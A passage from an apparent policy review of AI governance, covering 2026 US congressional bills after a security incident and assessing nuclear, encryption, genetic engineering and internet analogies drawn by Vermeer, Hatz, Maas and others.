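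The senators were more divided about slowing down. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," said Joni Ernst, a Republican. Gary Peters, a Democrat, also worried that limits would put the United States at a disadvantage if China did not adopt them. Ruben Gallego, also a Democrat, doubted that China's government, which tightly restricts the internet, would let AI agents run out of control. His argument is a reason to explore an agreement with China, but China could control AI at home without agreeing to develop it more slowly. Soviet scientists had joined the consensus at Asilomar, but that consensus was about how to do the research safely, and much less depended on who got ahead.

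Members of Congress began proposing laws soon after the break-in. By 23 July there was a House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down or restrict dangerous models (Sweezy, 2026, *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach*). The same day, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, proposed the FRONTIER Act with Democratic support. It would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, among other things (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). The timing alone does not show that the break-in prompted this second bill.

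By mid-September, 11 AI bills had passed committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That month, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute wrote to Senate leaders. It cited the summer's incidents and asked for binding standards set by the government, with mandatory independent audits (letter published by ARI, 2026).

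People who agreed that AI is dangerous still disagreed about what the rules should be. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considered the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make blocking a dangerous model harder than it already was. Anthropic's leader, Amodei, had by then called publicly for a slowdown, so a company may resist particular controls even when its leader accepts the risks.

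By early December there were three main proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and all would leave stronger state laws in place:

- **The revised FRONTIER Act** would set no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, who co-led the original, has not formally joined it.
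- **The MONITOR Act** would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government limit how fast the capabilities of the most advanced models grow.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a legal mechanism for a pause. Hashim and his co-authors point out that it could in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to begin.

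None of these bills is law. It is too early to say that the incident has failed to change the outcome, because five months is a short time for Congress and nuclear controls took far longer to build. So far the incident has led to serious legislative proposals and voluntary audits, but not to a pause.

#### The role of NIST

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had already published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks when Vermeer named it as a trusted convener. NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models and works with companies on standards.

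The White House did not put NIST in charge of its response to the break-in. The Super Intelligence Force has other leaders, and under the accord the companies use external auditors. The SAFE AI Act would give CAISI a much stronger role, with the power to limit the growth of capabilities and require companies to keep people in control of AI research.

That would be quite different from the work Vermeer has in mind for NIST, because the trusted bodies in his account helped researchers express their own norms rather than dictating the result. Companies may be less open with an office that can stop their work. But if the same limits applied to every American developer, none would have to fear that slowing down would put it behind a domestic rival.

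## How well the comparisons fit AI, and how other studies use analogies

Enough evidence now exists to try filling in the AI column that Vermeer left out of his table. Doing so also tests his three scenarios, because each assumes a particular combination of answers.

### The missing column

AI's barriers to entry are the hardest of its characteristics to assess. Vermeer puts them in the same class as those of nuclear technology. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the first attempts to control atomic energy, consider them lower. The barriers depend on what a newcomer is trying to do, which explains most of the disagreement.

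Few companies have the chips to build the world's best AI model. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop whose participants thought universities lacked the money and equipment even to reproduce commercial labs' results.

Lempert and colleagues cite DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, as a sign that useful AI tools may need much less investment than people had supposed, which would make catching up cheaper. Estimates that Chinese models lag American ones by 90 days compare countries, not open and closed models. But several of China's leading developers publish their weights, so the best models that anyone can download, without the cost of training them, are probably months, not years, behind the best closed ones.

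AI therefore needs two columns:

| Characteristic | A new leading model | An open-weight model some months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Poses a risk to security or safety | Yes | Yes, though usually less |
| Has dual use | Yes | Yes |
| Barriers to entry | High | Low for users, lower than before for developers |
| Depends on physical assets that someone can control | Yes, large numbers of advanced chips | Hardly, once the weights are public |

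The break-in at Hugging Face and the weaknesses that AI companies found in working encryption justify the "Yes" for risk in the leading models' column. The open-weight entry is less certain, because both cases involved leading companies. It depends on whether models that anyone can download gain the same abilities before defenders are prepared.

A new leading model thus meets most of the conditions for nuclear-style governance, while its open-weight successor fits the scenario where risks are high and barriers low. Vermeer would let different categories of AI follow different governance models, "provided that AI R&D can effectively be separated in this way". That separation is difficult here because the same capability moves from one category to the other over time. Controls on the leading model mostly delay the high-risk, low-barrier scenario.

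He does not say which scenario's advice should take priority when both apply and their advice conflicts. Export controls on chips may make sense for leading models, but they reduce American companies' sales, creating the conflict between national and economic security that he warns against in the low-barrier case. His general advice is to watch for changes and be ready to adapt. That is sensible, but a government could not use it to decide whether a few months' delay is worth the lost sales.

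The answer probably depends on what defenders can do with the time. Organisations can replace weak encryption because better methods exist. Defenders have fewer options against other harms. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas points out in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* that disclosing a software flaw has traditionally helped defenders, who can then fix it, but that the social weaknesses AI can exploit may be much more expensive or impossible to fix.

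### Genetic engineering as a model

The low-barrier scenario also conflicts with Vermeer's own comparison. He recommends the genetic engineering model for it, but AI that is risky, dual use, cheap to develop and hard to control physically matches encryption on every characteristic in his table. Genetic engineering differs from such AI on dual use and on physical assets.

Encryption can be the closest match to AI and still be a bad example to follow, because its governance failed. But a model from another field has to work under AI's conditions, and the differences Vermeer lists include much of what helped the biologists. AI lacks their strictly regulated physical materials and, in his account, their broad agreement about the risks. Yet he turns to genetic engineering as the model for the case where controlling physical assets may be impossible.

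He notes that AI and germline editing both attract a great deal of research funding, promise enormous benefits and draw international interest. These similarities are less reassuring than they appear, because germline editing is the part of the history in which agreement broke down. His better point is that researchers in both fields often warn of the dangers themselves. Employees of the leading AI companies did so in July 2026, so his statement about the lack of agreement is somewhat out of date.

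Low barriers to building AI also make agreement harder to reach than it was among the few recombinant DNA researchers. If people can build dangerous models on ordinary computers, a consensus among staff at the largest companies leaves out most of the people whose agreement is needed.

Vermeer anticipates part of this objection. He cautions that agreement may prove impossible, and says only that the genetic engineering model "may be more useful" than aggressive controls. His account gives little support for a further defense, that a trusted institution might create agreement where none exists, because the trusted bodies he describes clarified norms that researchers already held.

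This governance model may suit the companies that publish weights better than the people who download them. Training an AI model from scratch still costs far more than running one, so fairly few organisations can release a dangerous open-weight model. They could agree on what to test before release and what to withhold. Such a norm would fail if a single capable developer ignored it, but it would require agreement among dozens of organisations instead of millions of people.

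### The choice of cases

Vermeer chose technologies that people were already comparing with AI, so his report is more useful for checking their arguments than for finding better analogues. He also limited his table to characteristics that at least one of the four technologies had, which excluded any that are unique to AI.

Zaidi and Dafoe expect AI accidents to be harder to manage than nuclear accidents because bombs and power plants are not adaptive, intelligent systems. In Vermeer's histories, the closest parallel to AI that acts independently is the escaped microbe that biologists feared in the 1970s, which could have spread without anyone's help but could not have planned its actions.

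The table supports only limited conclusions because its four yes-or-no characteristics can combine in sixteen ways, and Vermeer has four examples. Encryption is the only one without a controllable physical asset, so anything else peculiar to encryption policy could equally explain why that policy failed. The internet gets a "Yes" for physical assets, but its success is not evidence for physical controls because the US government deliberately left its standards to engineers.

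Vermeer sets aside biological weapons, which may be the most relevant case for the low-barrier scenario. They could cause a catastrophe, and the materials and knowledge needed to make them also have ordinary medical uses. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it for years. A strong norm without a way to check compliance is close to what Vermeer recommends when physical control fails.

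Self-driving vehicles, which he leaves to future work, may fit his conditions for nuclear-style governance, yet few people would want international inspectors for cars. The conditions are therefore too loose to identify when the nuclear model is appropriate. They need to account for at least how much harm a failure could do and whether that harm would cross borders.

The cases also present governance mostly from a US perspective. The encryption case is about American export policy, and US agencies are the main government actors in the internet case. Vermeer mentions the European Union's AI Act only in a footnote. According to Hatz, that law draws on risk management from product safety law, an analogue missing from Vermeer's four. But Maas warns that treating AI as a product can miss risks that arise during development, as well as damage to fundamental rights that does not look like harm to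 a consumer.

### What other studies use history for

Greg Allen and Taniel Chan's earlier study, *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017), examined how the United States had managed nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biological technology. It starts from the government's aims and, as Hatz describes it, emphasises preserving American leadership, supporting peaceful use and reducing catastrophic risk. Vermeer starts from the properties of each technology, which makes it easier to ask when a policy would stop working, though Allen and Chan's approach makes it clearer whose interests a policy serves.

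Those interests are central to *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance* (2025), in which Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND examine when rivals accept limits. According to Hatz's summary, they conclude that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability would mean and see a benefit in mutual restraint. They also warn that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

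Vermeer puts more weight on agreement about the danger. Boudreaux and his colleagues' explanation fits the events of 2026 at least as well. At the Senate hearing after the break-in at Hugging Face, members of both parties objected to limits that China might not accept, and clearer evidence of danger would not remove that objection. An AI treaty may need both conditions, since a government that sees no danger has little reason to accept any limits.

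Zaidi and Dafoe examine one episode in more depth, the attempt to put atomic energy under international control between 1944 and 1951. Proposals that would normally have looked naive became official policy. At the end of 1945, Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on it. A US committee then asked consultants under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer to prepare a detailed plan, and in June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented a modified version to the commission. The Soviet Union replied with its own plan within days.

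By the middle of that year, the US administration had given up any hope it had for international control, although negotiations continued. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore describe support for radical schemes as potentially "tenuous and cynical". They found that people backed control for different reasons, that secrecy was an obstacle, and that officials muddled through with poor information more often than they followed a strategy. A company or government that publicly endorses an international AI agency may likewise not expect to be governed by one.

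Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that they study only one case, whose outcome a single large shock could have changed. They therefore treat the final failure as weak evidence and study how decision-makers formed beliefs and responded to information along the way. Vermeer could have used the same method to learn more from his four cases, where he mostly compares starting conditions with results. The method does not remove every bias. Zaidi and Dafoe rely largely on American history because historians have written much less about Soviet decisions.

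#### History as a way to think about the future

The RAND and Long Run Institute workshop that Lempert and colleagues describe used history to broaden people's thinking. In June 2024, twelve participants, including business leaders, technologists and two former members of Congress, spent a day on *backcasting*, which means starting from a desired future and working out how the world could have got there. One group received a 2045 in which AI supports direct democracy and a highly decentralised economy, and the other a world in which ordinary people live in harmony with AI-enhanced people.

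Over lunch the organisers presented three histories from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, about monopolies, investment booms and crashes, and technologies that displaced workers. Vermeer's cases barely cover any of these subjects. Before lunch the groups had mostly questioned the assumptions of their scenarios. Afterwards they discussed how to rebuild twentieth-century institutions and how government could regulate AI with so little in-house expertise. They also discussed whether large companies had responded to warnings about existential risk by proposing licences that would protect them from competition.

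Lempert and colleagues suggest that history broadened the discussion and made it more realistic. But no group continued without the historical cases, so the change might also have come from spending a morning on the problem. The organisers recommend designing future workshops to measure the effect. They also excluded catastrophic risks from the exercise, so it offers little help with the dangers that lead people to use the nuclear analogy.

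#### How comparisons steer policy

Maas focuses more on the effects of each analogy than on which one is correct. He collected 55 ways of describing AI, from "black box" and "brain" to "weapon" and "the new electricity", and listed the policy concerns each one highlights. Comparisons can influence what engineers build, which effects researchers study, which problems reach the political agenda, how officials frame them, and how legislators and courts apply the law.

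Metaphors have a limited influence on policy preferences. In a 2011 experiment that Maas cites, people who read a description of crime as a "beast" favoured law-and-order responses. Those who read about crime as a "virus" put more emphasis on measures resembling public health, but a majority of them still preferred law and order.

Maas's warning about definitions is more directly useful to people writing AI rules. In the 1990s the United States set export thresholds for "high-performance computers" as if the technology would change far less than it did. A threshold of computing power for AI, such as the one OpenAI proposed in 2023, could fail in the same way if developers learn to build more capable systems with less computing power. Maas recommends asking which features a comparison highlights, which it hides and what other comparisons were available. He does not say how to choose when two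 useful comparisons support opposite policies, as the nuclear and internet analogies often do.

### Analogies without close similarity

Hatz offers the most direct defence of comparisons that fit badly. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language works that used nuclear history, strategy or institutions to draw lessons for AI, and reviewed 43 of them. They address four problem areas:

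- **The early years of a powerful technology.** Toby Ord, for example, used Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project to argue against leaving AI safety work until just before a breakthrough. Even with very tight security, he thinks, rivals would be close behind and leave little time.
- **International security.** Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted nuclear deterrence into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the threat of attacks on AI infrastructure discourages any country from seeking dominance through superintelligence.
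- **International institutions and agreements.** The IAEA is a frequent model here, but most analyses also stress its limits, including its own trouble with enforcement. Many researchers prefer to combine functions from several institutions.
- **Safety regulation within a country.** Researchers look at how governments license nuclear plants, investigate accidents and assign liability.

Her main finding is that these works use the nuclear analogy for at least three purposes that do not require AI to closely resemble nuclear technology. They borrow concepts from it, such as deterrence, to help describe competition between states precisely, including where AI differs. They use it to warn about what will not work. They also use it to make bold proposals easier to discuss, because governments once seriously considered handing control of atomic energy to an international body.

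This answers some of the objections to Vermeer. He can use encryption as a warning without showing that AI is like encryption in every respect, and it is useful to learn that an agency like the IAEA would struggle to monitor software. The same point also weakens the objection that chips differ from uranium, at least when it is raised against people who do not want to copy the nuclear regime.

Hatz's account does not justify using genetic engineering as a model, because Vermeer recommends that approach and is not just learning from its failure. Even warnings need more similarity than Hatz's account may suggest, though Hatz accepts that all three uses benefit from some common ground. The cause of the outcome has to be similar, whatever the technologies have in common. The Baruch Plan is informative about AI only if the reason for its failure could recur, and rival governments can still suspect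 that a plan favours the leader. Asilomar is less applicable to models that anyone can download, because its success depended on a small community that agreed about the risks.

The evidence for bolder options is weaker. The Baruch Plan shows that governments may discuss radical control, but they did not adopt the plan. Hatz's selection also favours a positive verdict on the analogy, because she left out works that made no recommendations for AI, and people who think the analogy is useless have less reason to write the kind of study she reviewed. Her sample does include critics of an "IAEA for AI".

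AI Frontiers argues that the nuclear framework inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. Hatz's three purposes do not remove this problem. She replies that policymakers already use the analogy, so researchers should examine it critically. That is a good reason to study nuclear history, but not to give it priority over aviation, medicine or finance.

Her fourth area partly meets this concern, because many of its studies cover those industries alongside nuclear power. Vermeer concentrates on nuclear weapons and says almost nothing about how governments regulate private reactor operators in their own countries. One idea from that field is *affirmative safety*, which requires developers to show that their activities keep certain risks below thresholds set in advance. Another comes from nuclear liability law, which often makes the operator responsible for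 an accident and requires insurance, with a cap on total liability or a government guarantee.

These rules resemble the approval requirements, audits and liability that Congress was considering in late 2026 more closely than an international inspectorate does. They also don't require rivals to agree first. AI would still be hard to regulate this way because its developers hold most of the expertise and cannot fully explain how their systems work. Nuclear regulation also relies on an operator that authorities can inspect or sue, whereas thousands of people may be running copies of an open-weight model.
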